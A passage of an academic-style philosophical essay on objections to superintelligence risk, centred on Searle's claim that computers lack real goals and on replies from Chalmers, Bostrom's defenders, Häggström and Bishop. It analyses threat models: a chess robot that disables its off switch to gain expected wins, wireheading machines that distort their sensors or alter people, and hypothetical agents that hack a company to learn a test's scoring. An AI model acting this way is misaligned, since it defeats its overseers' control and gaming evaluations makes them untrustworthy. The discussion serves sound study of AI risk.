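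The chapter considers only the part of Chalmers's paper arguing that superintelligence will come. The paper also discusses what such machines would value, a question Awret (2012) raised again in his *Introduction* to the symposium. He mentions computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for machines that rewrite their own values, and the possibility that they will one day decide to rid the planet of sentient biological beings.

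Bringsjord and his co-authors don't address the orthogonality or convergence thesis. This would be reasonable if they had shown that superintelligence won't come, but they say only that belief in it lacks support. Their test is for beliefs about events, and neither thesis predicts that a superintelligence will exist, so the test doesn't count against either of them. The same is true of Nordmann's "if and then" critique.

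## John Searle's argument that computers have no goals

Bringsjord and his co-authors had left aside the question of what the machines would want. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, answered that a computer could not want anything. He had argued since 1980 that running a program is not enough to give a machine a mind, and he used this view to reject Bostrom's warning in "What Your Computer Can't Know," a review in the October 9, 2014 issue of *The New York Review of Books*.

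The review also covered *The 4th Revolution* by Luciano Floridi, who describes people as living in an "infosphere," an environment of information. Searle thought both authors had overlooked the role of consciousness. In his view, information and computation exist in machines only because conscious beings interpret them. Floridi called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided" in a letter to The New York Review of Books, but the philosopher Colin McGinn (2014) praised it for exposing confusions behind much talk about computers.

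### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument is a thought experiment from 1980, which he intended to be conclusive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Someone who knows English but no Chinese sits in a room with a huge set of English instructions. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the instructions call for and passes them back. If the instructions are good enough, the people outside will think they are writing to a fluent speaker, but the person inside understands none of the conversation.

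Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it follows rules about the shapes of symbols (syntax) but has no access to their meaning (semantics). He concluded that syntax is not enough for semantics. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he contrasted programs, which only manipulate symbols, with brains, which attach meaning to them.

Searle's thought experiment assumes a program that converses perfectly in Chinese, so progress in AI can't refute his argument in the way that it made Bringsjord's examples from 2012 out of date.

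Critics made three main objections, and Searle answered each by changing the story:

- **The whole system understands.** The person is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions, and the system may understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle replied that the person could memorize the instructions and work outdoors. The person would then be the whole system and would still understand nothing.
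- **A robot would understand.** Symbols might acquire meaning if cameras and mechanical arms connected them to the things they stand for. Searle replied that signals from a camera would reach the room as more symbols, and the person wouldn't even know that they came from a camera.
- **A simulated brain would understand.** A program could copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that the person could reproduce the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, again without understanding Chinese.

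Daniel Dennett complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle had presented the argument "basically unchanged, for fifteen years" and had never answered his critics in detail. This is too harsh, given the three replies above, but all three rely on the intuition that if the person doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else does. A critic can answer that memorizing the instructions would create a second mind in the same head, one that the person knows nothing about.

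The idea that the system understands sounds strange, but so is the case itself. If the program needs a billion steps to answer one question, a person performing one step a second will take almost 32 years. We have no experience of anything like this, so we have little reason to trust our intuitions about it. This weakens Searle's proof, but it doesn't show that the system understands.

Chalmers disagreed with Searle about simulated brains, and thought that a machine with the same internal computational structure as a person would share the important inner aspects of that person's mind. To support this, he imagined engineers replacing someone's neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond to signals in the same way, so that the person's behavior never changes. If consciousness disappears, it must either vanish with a single neuron or fade away while the person keeps saying that nothing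 is different. Chalmers found both implausible. Searle thought the second could happen, and imagined a patient who slowly goes blind but hears their own voice report that they can see. Since the patient would behave the same way in either case, testing their behavior couldn't show whether Chalmers or Searle was right.

### What depends on an observer

The 2014 review relies more heavily on another distinction, between *observer-independent* things, which exist whatever anyone thinks about them, and *observer-relative* things, which exist only because people treat something in a certain way. In *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014), Ned O'Gorman, who studies communication, gives mountains and molecules as examples of observer-independent things, and money and marriage as examples of observer-relative ones. Banknotes would stop being money if everyone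 died, though they would still be paper.

Searle treats consciousness as observer-independent. A pain exists only if someone feels it, but that person has the pain even if nobody else knows about it or calls it pain. In a 1995 book quoted in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), Searle wrote that a statement such as "I now have a pain in my lower back" reports an objective fact about something subjective.

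Searle used the example of adding 2 and 2. He argued that when a person does the sum, the computation is real whether or not anyone is watching. In a pocket calculator, only the changes in electrical state are real in this sense, and they count as addition because people interpret them that way.

To illustrate Searle's point, suppose a calculator represents each number by the voltages on four wires, each either high or low. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the pattern low-low-high-low is the binary number 0010, or 2. But someone could let low stand for 1 and high for 0, and the same pattern would be 1101, or 13.

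| | First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voltages** | low-low-high-low | low-low-high-low | low-high-low-low |
| **High stands for 1** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Low stands for 1** | 13 | 13 | 11 |

Under the first reading, the circuit adds two numbers. Under the second, it adds the two numbers plus 1, and subtracts 16 when the total is too big for four wires, as in 13 + 13 + 1 − 16 = 11. The voltages are the same under both readings, and physics alone gives no reason to prefer either. People choose the first because they built the calculator to add.

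This argument goes further than the Chinese room, in which Searle had accepted that computers manipulate symbols and denied only that they understand them. Here he denied that a machine contains any symbols until someone treats its states as symbols. As Preston reconstructs the argument, computation is a matter of syntax, and syntax is observer-relative, so computation is too. The meaning of a thought doesn't depend on an observer, so computation can't give a thought its meaning.

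Critics answer that people aren't free to interpret a machine however they like. Under both readings of the circuit, the output depends on the two inputs in a fixed way, whereas a brick doesn't respond to inputs at all. Searle once claimed that, on the usual definition, even the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program. Critics replied that the wall would not respond correctly if someone typed a different letter. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought this made little difference because, as Preston explains, he considered the point about syntax more fundamental.

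Searle was right that nothing in the circuit makes its output mean 4 rather than 11. But the circuit's pattern of causes and effects is the same under either reading, and would exist even if nobody interpreted it. Chalmers thought the mind depended on a pattern of this kind. Someone who agrees with him can accept everything Searle said about numerals and still believe a machine with the right pattern would have a mind.

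The review also compared human thinking with a laptop's spell-checking program. In the forum discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), the commenter rgb objected that this comparison can't rule out a computer having psychological states. Searle could reply that a more complicated program only manipulates more symbols. But that reply depends on his general argument, which the spell-checker comparison doesn't strengthen.

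Bringsjord also tried to refute the review. In *What your computer still can't know*, Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen defended Searle by arguing that Turing machines can't compute "consequential information" unless someone observes their output.

### From computation to motivation

Searle's case against Bostrom can be set out in five steps:

1. Computation is observer-relative, and consciousness is observer-independent.
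2. So computation alone can't make a machine conscious.
3. Nothing else about computers makes them conscious.
4. Only a conscious being can have real motivation.
5. Therefore, computers have no real motivation and can't set out on their own to destroy people.

Searle applied this reasoning to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote that to play chess, Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing, and of such things as a knight threatening his queen. Deep Blue was conscious of nothing, so in Searle's view it did not literally play chess. In passages that MIRI quotes, he likewise concluded that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency."

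Searle claimed that motivation requires consciousness, but he didn't require every desire to be conscious all the time. According to Thomas Nagel's review of an earlier Searle book in The New York Review of Books, Searle's premise was that mental states are either conscious or could become so. A sleeping student still wants to finish her degree, and she can wake up and think about it. On Searle's view, a computer has no consciousness, so it can't become conscious of a desire.

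Many philosophers and psychologists would instead define a desire by what it does. On this view, thirst is whatever makes an animal look for water and stop when it has drunk enough. Searle thought such definitions were far too broad. He could object that they imply a sunflower really wants sunlight because it turns toward the sun. According to a London Review of Books article on his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he distinguished the "intrinsic" intentionality of real mental states from the "as if" intentionality of thermostats, computers and sunflowers. (Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather.)

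Searle's opponents can agree that a sunflower has no desires without agreeing that this is because it lacks consciousness. A sunflower has one simple response, whereas a chess program can find a new route to a win when its opponent blocks the old one. Dennett saw only differences of degree between thermostats, chess programs and people. If he was right, there is no exact point at which "as if" desires become real ones.

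The third step, that nothing else about computers makes them conscious, is the weakest. The argument about observers shows at most that computing doesn't make a machine conscious. But Searle agreed that the machine's electrical processes are observer-independent, and those might produce consciousness as processes in neurons do. In an earlier reply to the biologist John Maynard Smith in The New York Review of Books, Searle denied having shown that "a computer can't be conscious." He claimed only that a program doesn't guarantee a mind. In 1990 he wrote that, for all anyone knew, people might be able to build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

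Searle needed evidence about computers' hardware to say in 2014 that they have no motivation. He could fairly say that nobody had any reason to think a laptop's circuits produced consciousness, but he also admitted that nobody knew how much of the brain's biochemistry was essential to it. Without knowing what produces consciousness, he could consider a conscious computer very unlikely but couldn't rule it out, so his reassurance about future computers was more confident than his premises allowed.

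J. Mark Bishop, a cognitive scientist at Goldsmiths in London, made a similar argument against conscious computers in a March 2015 essay. He also noted that warnings about AI were not new. In 1997, his former colleague Kevin Warwick had claimed that some robots already had the "brain power of an insect" and predicted that robots with the brain power of a cat, and then of a human, would soon follow.

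### What Searle conceded

Searle accepted that computers could be dangerous. He thought it easy to imagine someone programming robots "to kill every recognizable human in sight." Peter Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, compares this to the misuse of other tools, from fires to nuclear reactions. In Searle's view, the motive in such a case belongs to the programmer.

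Searle also agreed that consciousness is irrelevant to many tasks, such as flying a plane or winning at chess. According to Olle Häggström's *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, he even accepted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all of a brain's outward behavior. But in a passage that Bill Hibbard quotes in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014), Searle said that anyone trying to build an artificial brain should ignore behavior and concentrate on the inner processes.

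Searle thought a conscious artificial brain was possible. He compared it to an artificial heart, which pumps blood even though it contains no muscle. A computer model of a heart may help engineers design the pump, but it moves no blood. Similarly, an artificial brain would have to produce consciousness, not just simulate a brain. The Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid reports that he also told a conference that machines had no intelligence at all, but that a conscious machine was possible in theory.

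O'Gorman objects that an artificial heart duplicates only some of what a heart does. It may pump blood, but he questions whether it can skip a beat in a moment of terror. He would place concepts, models and duplicates on a continuum. A good answer for Searle is that patients need a pump and don't care whether it skips a beat. But this answer works because everyone agrees about what a heart is for. People agree less about whether a brain's essential work is to produce consciousness or to guide behavior.

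Searle's concession about artificial brains matters because Bostrom's argument covers superintelligence of any design. A conscious artificial brain could have real desires, including malicious ones. Searle's argument applies only to computers as he understood them, and it gives no reason to think that people could not build such a brain or that it could not become more intelligent than humans.

### Alva Noë and the requirement of life

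In 2014 and 2015 Alva Noë, another Berkeley philosopher, argued that machines lack intelligence because they are not alive. He and Searle reached similar conclusions about existing computers, but Searle required consciousness rather than life. A conscious artificial brain without living tissue would meet Searle's requirement but not Noë's.

One reason to connect intelligence with life is that a living creature has to find food and avoid injury, so it has something at stake in what it does. A calculator has nothing at stake, and a wrong answer matters only to the person using it. This explains more directly than the Chinese room argument why a machine might have no goals of its own.

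It is hard to say what being alive involves. Engineers might build a robot that must find its own fuel and repair its own parts or stop working permanently. If that is enough for life, engineers could make living machines. If life also requires cells, growth or an evolutionary history, someone who holds Noë's view has to explain why those features matter to intelligence. Searle at least had a direct answer for why consciousness matters, since it is hard to say what wanting something would be like without ever being aware of anything.

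### Searle's account of Bostrom

Searle wrote that Bostrom was warning of an "impending apocalypse" and claiming that "we will soon have intelligent computers." MIRI replies that this reverses Bostrom's position. Bostrom thought the surveyed AI researchers had given too little weight to the possibility that human-level AI would arrive late. He also notes in his book that people had been predicting human-level machines since the 1940s, often within about 20 years, and that the expected date had moved a year later every year.

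Searle's "soon" had some basis, because Bostrom thought human-level machines had a fairly sizable chance of arriving by mid-century. Bostrom also expected superintelligence to follow quickly once they existed, but that is a separate claim. As MIRI points out, someone can believe that quantum computers will transform computer security as soon as they arrive without believing that they will arrive soon. Searle's summary fits Kurzweil's views much better, and Searle had reviewed one of Kurzweil's books for The New York Review of Books in 1999.

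Searle also wrote that, according to Bostrom, superintelligent computers were "quite likely to rise up and destroy us all." This is closer to Bostrom's view in the book. He considered catastrophe a plausible default outcome if people failed to prepare, though he also thought extremely good outcomes were possible. But "rise up" is misleading because it suggests that the computers would rebel out of resentment.

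The same problem affects the word "malicious." Searle argued that if people feared "a maliciously motivated superintelligence," the malice had to be real. But Bostrom's typical examples are machines that calculate digits of pi or make paperclips with no malice toward anyone. He calls some failures "malignant," but he means they are so disastrous that people would get no second chance.

Bostrom had anticipated Searle's objection. In a note, he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality." He thinks it could, contrary to Searle, but says the question "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book." MIRI notes that Searle never mentions this passage. Searle could have argued that Bostrom was wrong to set the question aside, but he wrote as if Bostrom's case depended on it.

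Bostrom's choice of words made the misreading easier. He wrote about goals, motivation and a superintelligent "will," which many readers would take as names for mental states. If they are, Searle's argument implies that the orthogonality and convergence theses don't apply to computers, because both concern agents with final goals. But Bostrom's defense of orthogonality also covers systems that steer reliably toward some outcome without anything like beliefs or desires. If both theses are read as including such systems, Searle's argument doesn't count against either.

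Searle's review describes machines that people program to kill and machines that decide to kill because of their own desires. Bostrom was mainly worried about a third kind, which does harm while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, as Omohundro's chess robot would.

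## Whether a machine needs real goals to be dangerous

Searle argued that no computer will ever understand, believe or want anything just because it runs a program. He concluded that superintelligent computers would never set out on their own to destroy people. Several critics replied that this doesn't follow even if he was right about programs, because his arguments concern what goes on inside a machine and not what it does, which is how it would harm people.

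The Chinese room argument places no limit on a machine's behavior, since the person in the room answers every question well. If the questions came from a power company and the answers controlled the switches on its grid, instructions that led to a bad answer would cut off a city's power, even though the person copying out the symbols didn't know they concerned electricity.

### Danger in what a machine does

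Chalmers had made this reply in 2010, four years before Searle's review. In a passage quoted in Forumite's discussion thread, he stipulates that "intelligence" in his argument refers only to behavior and dispositions to behave. By behavior he means a system's physical outputs, and its dispositions include what it would do in situations that haven't yet come up, such as an attempt to switch it off. If machines produce "apparently superintelligent outputs," he wrote, "they will have a transformative impact on the rest of the world," whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent. But that impact could be good, so this passage alone doesn't show that there is any danger.

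Bostrom also left consciousness out of his definition of superintelligence and set aside the question of "true intentionality." Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued more bluntly in a comment on Searle's review dated September 20, 2014, that Searle had things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behavior and consciousness is irrelevant to it. Google was already working hard to make its self-driving cars safe, though nobody thought the cars were conscious. Hibbard expected far greater danger from computers that ran the world economy and kept every human constant company.

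Hibbard also listed dangers that require no malice. Two are forms of "wireheading," in which a machine gets a high score without doing its job. It might distort its own observations, or it might change whoever approves of its actions. For instance, a companion machine that is supposed to please people could alter them until anything pleases them. Hibbard added that people would use superintelligent machines to compete with one another and would be careless about the dangers as they did so. Searle had traced a killer robot's motive to its programmer, but in Hibbard's case the programmers only want to win and don't intend any harm either.

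In MIRI's reply to Searle, Rob Bensinger distinguishes two stories about dangerous AI. In one, machines become more human as they become more intelligent, until they acquire pride, resentment or greed and rebel. In Bostrom's story, machines get better at planning and at building and testing predictive models. Programmers have commercial reasons to develop these abilities even if they never build a machine with emotions. Such a machine could treat people as resources or competitors simply by carrying out the actions its planning ranked highest.

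Bensinger uses the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of harm without malice. In 2012, defective code in its trading algorithms made millions of unintended decisions over 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. The example shows that software can do great damage without a motive, but not that it would resist correction.

Bensinger says Bostrom's argument makes three assumptions about software:

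- Faulty code can have effects in the real world.
- Someone could write a program that does for physical objects in general what Deep Blue did for chess pieces.
- A mismatch between what the programmers intended and what they wrote would not necessarily stop the program from working.

The Knight Capital case establishes the first claim. The second is a large assumption, essentially that superintelligence is possible. The third can hold even though many programming errors simply make a program crash. An error in the score that a program maximizes need not affect its ability to plan, since the same planning method can work with many different scores.

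Bensinger argues that the mental words are inessential by imagining someone trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would care about which outcomes Deep Blue tends to produce and how good it is at producing them, but would hardly care whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

### Searle's answer about malice

Searle accepted that behavior is enough for tasks such as flying planes, but he thought that anyone who feared a malicious superintelligence should care whether the malice was real. He was right if they feared the malice itself. But people mainly fear that a superintelligence would kill them, and it might do that without malice, as an avalanche might.

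Real malice would still make a difference. A person who hates you looks for ways to hurt you, and tries another if the first one fails. A machine without malice does harm only as a means to completing its task or as a side effect. Searle's view rules out cruelty for its own sake, which is some comfort, but not much if harming people would help with a great many tasks, as the convergence thesis implies.

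Bensinger compares such a machine to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, just by being good at taking limited resources. The comparison illustrates the point but is weak evidence about how machines will behave, because invasive species are descended from animals and plants that competed to survive, whereas engineers design machines and can test them.

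### Convergence without wanting

A better test of Searle's answer is to state the convergence thesis without using any mental words. A *functional goal* is an outcome toward which a system's behavior is reliably organized, whether or not the system wants anything. The argument then runs:

1. A system has a functional goal, G, which its behavior promotes in a wide range of circumstances.
2. The system predicts the results of possible actions and carries out the action that its predictions rank highest for G.
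3. Its predictions cover the wider world, including whether the system keeps running and what resources it controls.
4. For most goals, a system that keeps running and controls more resources can bring about more of G.
5. So in many situations the system will act to keep itself running and to gain resources, unless something in its ranking or its surroundings counts against this.

Omohundro's chess robot illustrates the argument. Suppose the robot ranks plans by expected wins over the next 100 games, wins 90% of the games it plays, and estimates a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before the first game. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 0.9 × 90 = 81 wins. If it spends the time of two games disabling the switch, it can play the other 98, and its expected total is 88.2 wins. The robot disables the switch because that plan has more expected wins, whether or not it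 is aware of anything.

If the chance of being switched off were 1%, the robot would leave the switch alone, because that would give 89.1 expected wins. At 2%, the two plans are equally good. This agrees with Bostrom's claim that convergence gives a system a reason to act, which other reasons can outweigh. Deep Blue predicted only chess positions, so it did not satisfy step 3 and never had such a reason.

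The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same reply by adding "z-," for "zombie," to the names of mental states. A z-desire is whatever structure in a computer plays the role that a desire plays in a person. Häggström points out that Searle admitted a program might duplicate all of a brain's outward behavior. A person can come to want to wipe out humanity, so Searle must either accept that a computer duplicate of that person could form a z-desire to do the same or take back his admission.

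Häggström's other example is a chess program that evaluates positions using many adjustable numbers. It tunes them by playing fast games against versions of itself and keeping the values that seem to win. It may come to give a high value to having both rooks on the c-file when the pawns are arranged in a certain way, and so tend to move its rooks there, though no programmer told it to. Häggström asks why a superintelligent machine that makes paperclips couldn't form a z-desire to remove humanity in the same way. The example shows that programs can acquire intermediate goals their designers didn't foresee. But the rooks and the c-file belong to a small world that the programmers defined, and a machine would need to make much broader predictions before it could acquire the goal of removing people.

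Searle could object that functional goals are observer-relative, like the numbers in a pocket calculator. If people decided to call checkmate a defeat, they could describe a chess program as trying to lose. But the program would still reach positions where the opponent's king can't escape, against many different opponents, and that pattern in its behavior doesn't depend on what anyone calls it.

Searle could also argue that no machine could plan so well without being conscious, and MIRI admits that nobody can rule this out. But if computers can be conscious, a capable one might have the real motives that Searle said computers lack. If they can't, no computer will plan well enough to be superintelligent, which would remove the danger from computers. Searle could not claim this, though, without withdrawing his admission about outward behavior.

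Searle's view also undermines some people's hope that a superintelligence will see what is good and then do it. If computers understand nothing, they can't see what is good, so however well they plan, they won't correct a bad functional goal through understanding. Searle's premises are therefore consistent with the orthogonality thesis, if we read it as a claim about functional goals.

Bensinger notes that we can predict what a bear will do, and protect ourselves from it, without first deciding whether bears are conscious. Consciousness would still matter in other ways, he points out, because people would have to consider a conscious machine's welfare.

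### Bringsjord and Pietarinen

In 2015 a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association published Bringsjord's article "A Refutation of Searle on Bostrom (re: Malicious Machines) and Floridi (re: Information)." Readers might have expected Bringsjord to side with Searle, because Bringsjord had called belief in the singularity a kind of faith and thought the human mind could do things that no Turing machine can.

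Bringsjord can consistently make the charge of faith and reject Searle's argument. The charge concerns whether superintelligent machines will come within a century, whereas Searle claimed that they would be harmless in one respect even if they did come.

The philosopher Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen defended Searle against Bringsjord's refutation the following year. Pietarinen thinks Bostrom and Floridi share an unspoken assumption he calls "universalism of meaning." In his own view, information is a property of signs, and signs need minds to interpret them, so a Turing machine can't compute "consequential information" if nobody observes its output.

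Pietarinen's view may be a good account of information, but a program's output can have consequences, in the ordinary sense, without an observer. A program that opens a dam's gates at the wrong moment floods the valley below whether or not anyone reads its output. Pietarinen's view supports Searle's reassurance only if a machine without an interpreter would be bad at steering events. Chess programs are evidence against this, at least within chess, because they choose winning moves without anyone interpreting the intermediate steps.

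### Bishop's artificial stupidity

In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop denies that computers can be conscious, understand anything or have mathematical insight. But he thinks existing AI poses an "existential threat."

Bishop relies on Searle for the claim about understanding, and on the physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem for the claim about insight. His argument about consciousness, "Dancing with Pixies," is his own. It tries to show that if a program could make a computer conscious, everything else would be conscious too. Suppose a program, given a particular input, passes through the states A, B, A and C while a rock passes through four slightly different physical states. Someone can label the rock's first and third states A, the second B and the fourth C, so that the rock has gone through the same sequence as the computer. If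 the sequence is enough to produce an experience, the rock has that experience too, and so does a cup of tea. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no program can produce consciousness.

A critic can reply that the rock matches only one run of the program, and would not have followed the program through different states if the input had been different. Bishop deliberately considers a single run, and he could answer that what a machine experiences now shouldn't depend on what it would have done with another input. Whoever is right about experience, the argument can't show that functional goals are everywhere, because a system has a functional goal only if its behavior promotes an outcome in many different circumstances. Even if a rock's states match those of a chess program during one game, the rock can't win games against opponents.

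Bishop concludes that there is a "humanity gap" between minds and computers, and that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the same AI alone. This goes beyond his premises. Lacking consciousness would make an AI less capable only if consciousness improved its performance, and Bishop expects computers to keep getting better at many particular tasks. Only one of his three arguments, the one from Gödel's theorem, is directly about an ability, and he acknowledges that other writers have criticized it heavily.

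The threat he has in mind is "Artificial Stupidity," meaning poorly designed automatic systems that interact without human supervision. In April 2011, two competing pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology book, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, to $23,698,655.93. If one program always matches its rival's price and the other always charges 25% more than its rival, a $40 book passes $23 million after 60 rounds. The price results from two rules that nobody considered together, and neither program has an enormous price as its goal, even in the functional sense.

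Bishop fears something similar between armies. In 2010 South Korea installed robots armed with machine guns near its border with North Korea. People operated these robots from a command center, but Bishop imagines two partly autonomous robot armies facing each other, where a minor incursion could escalate into nuclear war. Whether this is an "existential threat" depends on the size of the war. His example of a book price can't establish that, though it does show how quickly automatic systems can leave the range their designers had in mind.

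Bishop argues that a machine's lack of understanding makes it more dangerous. The law requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from other people, which often means working out what someone intends. Bishop quotes a Human Rights Watch report in which Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, one of Bringsjord's co-authors, argue that a system without emotions couldn't use its own states to predict the emotions of others. The same report describes a frightened mother running toward her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may recognize her fear and hold fire, while a robot may detect only two armed people and a third running toward it.

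His warning therefore calls for different precautions from Bostrom's. A pricing program or a border robot does not resist being switched off, so people can prevent much of the danger by supervising such systems and banning some weapons. These precautions might not be enough for a system that met all the conditions of the functional argument.

### What real goals might add

Bishop also offers the start of a better defense of Searle. He writes that apparently goal-directed behavior in a robot is at best "merely the reflection of a deep rooted longing in its designer." He argues that a robot unable to form its own goals has no basis for trying to subjugate people unless an engineer explicitly programs it to.

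Häggström's chess program is a partial answer, because it acquired a goal that no engineer had programmed, though only as a means of winning, which its designers had chosen. A defender of Searle can accept this and ask why a machine would go on pursuing any end when conditions change. If a heater breaks, a person who wants to be warm can put on a coat, light a fire or visit a neighbor, but a thermostat only keeps sending its signal to the heater. The person's desire covers ways of getting warm that nobody listed in advance, while the thermostat's functional goal is limited to what its mechanism does.

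Past behavior may not reveal how far a machine's goal extends. The behavior of a robot that has cleaned 1,000 rooms might be organized toward clean rooms, toward a low reading on its dirt sensor, or only toward repeating movements that have worked before. All three fit its record, but if its brush broke, the first might lead it to look for another brush, the second to cover the sensor, and the third to carry on uselessly. On this defense, a real desire would determine which end the robot was pursuing. Without one, nothing guarantees that it will pursue the same end in new conditions, let alone seek unlimited resources for it.

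The convergence argument needs a goal that holds up in a wide range of circumstances, but it doesn't prove that machines will have one. This is a serious objection to the assumption that every capable machine will be a relentless maximizer. Bostrom's point about goal-content integrity doesn't answer it. A system that already plans for a goal has a reason to keep that goal, but this doesn't explain how the system came to plan for it.

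However, the objection doesn't show that consciousness makes the difference. People with real desires drop out of college, forget their plans and change their minds, so real desires don't guarantee stable pursuit. A machine without real desires might still pursue a goal persistently, because engineers want machines that keep working when something unexpected happens, and customers will pay for them. A cleaning robot, for example, is a better product if it can find another brush. The defense therefore leaves open the empirical question of how stable and far-reaching the functional goals of actual machines are.

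### Beliefs and desires in language models

Philosophers now ask this question about language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of such states. It argues that, by these definitions, there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. A delivery robot with a map and a destination would be a simple example.

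The same work recognizes that language models are a harder case, because they may give inconsistent answers to different users or when someone rewords a question. Critics also suspect that a language model may be only a "stochastic parrot," which puts words together by probability without understanding them. But some AI researchers think that AI systems develop "world models," the internal representations of their surroundings that agents need. The work treats it as "largely an empirical matter" whether AI systems have beliefs and other such stable states. Searle would have disagreed, since he thought no amount of consistent behavior could turn a computer's states into real beliefs.

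Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, is much closer to Searle. He argues that a language model's apparent intentionality is derived from people and not intrinsic to the model. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If it gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, it will answer "no" about three times in ten. Keshet denies that this variation amounts to choice. He concludes that language models lack the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. This is a good reason not to blame them for harm, but it doesn't suggest that they will cause less of it.

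Random variation affects how stable a system's goals are. Suppose a plan takes 50 steps, and a system has a 98% chance of staying on course at each one. If it can't recover from a mistake, it finishes only about 36% of the time, so it would often fail at the long plans that worried Bostrom. But if the chance at each step rises to 99.9%, it finishes about 95% of the time. Any reassurance from unstable goals may therefore not last as engineers make systems more reliable.

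*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It discusses an argument by the philosopher Grindrod, who draws on Ruth Millikan's theory that words have functions. On that theory, a word is about something if it does its job by using a mapping between the word and some state of affairs, as "rain" does when it helps people tell one another about the weather. Grindrod argues that language models use a mapping of this kind to produce words, so their words are about things in the world. The paper replies that even if Grindrod is right, the model may not use the mapping intentionally, so the argument doesn't justify attributing a mind to it.

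These disagreements are partly about definitions. Keshet could accept that a delivery robot has a map and a destination and still deny that it has intrinsic intentionality. Someone using the looser definitions could agree with him about how the robot works and expect the same behavior from it. For judging the risk, it matters more whether a system keeps steering toward an outcome when people reword its instructions or put obstacles in its way.

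Suppose a group of AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into an outside company's computers to find out how the test was scored. This would be goal-directed behavior well beyond what the developers intended, but someone who agrees with Searle could accept that description and still deny that any of the agents wanted anything.

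## Jaron Lanier, Rodney Brooks and "The Myth of AI"

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, was less concerned with Searle's question of whether a computer could want anything than with what happens to people who believe that it can. In November 2014 he talked for an hour to John Brockman of the website Edge about news reports in which Hawking and Musk had called AI dangerous. Brockman published the talk as "The Myth of AI" and noted that Bostrom's new book had informed the debate. Eighteen people accepted his invitation to comment in up to 500 words.

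Among the commenters, Smolin and Pinker doubted the fears about AI, while Stuart Russell defended them. MIRI singled out the writer Pamela McCorduck's comment for praise. She agreed with Bostrom that the perils of smart machines were as real as the benefits, and she expected ethicists, jurists, computer scientists and others to work out slowly what such machines should do, and to keep revising their answers.

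Another commenter, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had just made his own case in the essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which the website Robohub reprinted three days before Lanier's talk appeared. Neither man is an academic philosopher, but both argued about what words such as "intelligence" mean and how much one can conclude from a machine's successes.

### The people behind the machine

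Lanier distinguished the techniques of AI, which he admired and had worked on, from the story of AI as the creation of superior beings. He thought the harm came from the story, and that the biggest threat was probably the one "due to AI not actually existing."

His main example was translation. For three decades, researchers tried and failed to find a compact algorithm that could translate with the help of two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere instead collected a huge number of human translations and wrote programs that matched phrases in a new document with phrases in those examples. The results were readable and useful. But slang and current events change daily, so companies have to keep gathering fresh examples from millions of translators, who don't know about it and aren't paid for it.

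Lanier argued that translators were losing income even though machine translation would stop working properly without them, unlike the makers of buggy whips, who lost their trade because nobody needed whips any more. He blamed this partly on companies presenting such services as freestanding intelligent beings with names like Siri and Cortana. Keeping up that illusion, he argued, means ignoring everyone whose work went into the machine. He did not think free online services made up for the lost pay. He said that a musician who lives from gig to gig has nothing to fall back on when a child gets sick, and that people invented things such as savings and employment for this reason.

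Lanier was right about the hidden labor, but he probably blamed the myth too much for that labor going unpaid. A company has a reason not to pay for anything it can take for free, whatever its customers believe about machines. A machine's reliance on people's work also doesn't limit what it can do later. Students learn most of what they know from others and still act on their own, and Häggström's chess program improved by playing against versions of itself.

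Lanier also worried that people accept a program's advice because they think it is intelligent. Suppose a website recommends a film to everyone and 80% of them watch it. The site might conclude from its records that people like the film, but it can't tell how many would have watched it anyway. Lanier said that only observations free of the site's influence could separate measurement from manipulation, and that there was no way to know how much of each was going on. The first claim is correct, but the second is too strong, because the site could withhold the recommendation from a random group. If only 30% of that group watched the film, the recommendation would account for the other 50 percentage points.

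Lanier had made a more general version of this point in his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, he wrote that the Turing test "cuts both ways." If a judge mistakes a computer for a person, the computer may have become smarter, or the judge may have lowered their standards. According to The Fortnightly Review (2010), the book's central thesis is that people "degrade themselves in order to make machines seem smart all the time." One of his examples was a Microsoft Word feature that often guessed wrongly that the user wanted to start an outline. The user then had to work around the guess, and Lanier thought the feature's real function was to promote the idea that computers understand people.

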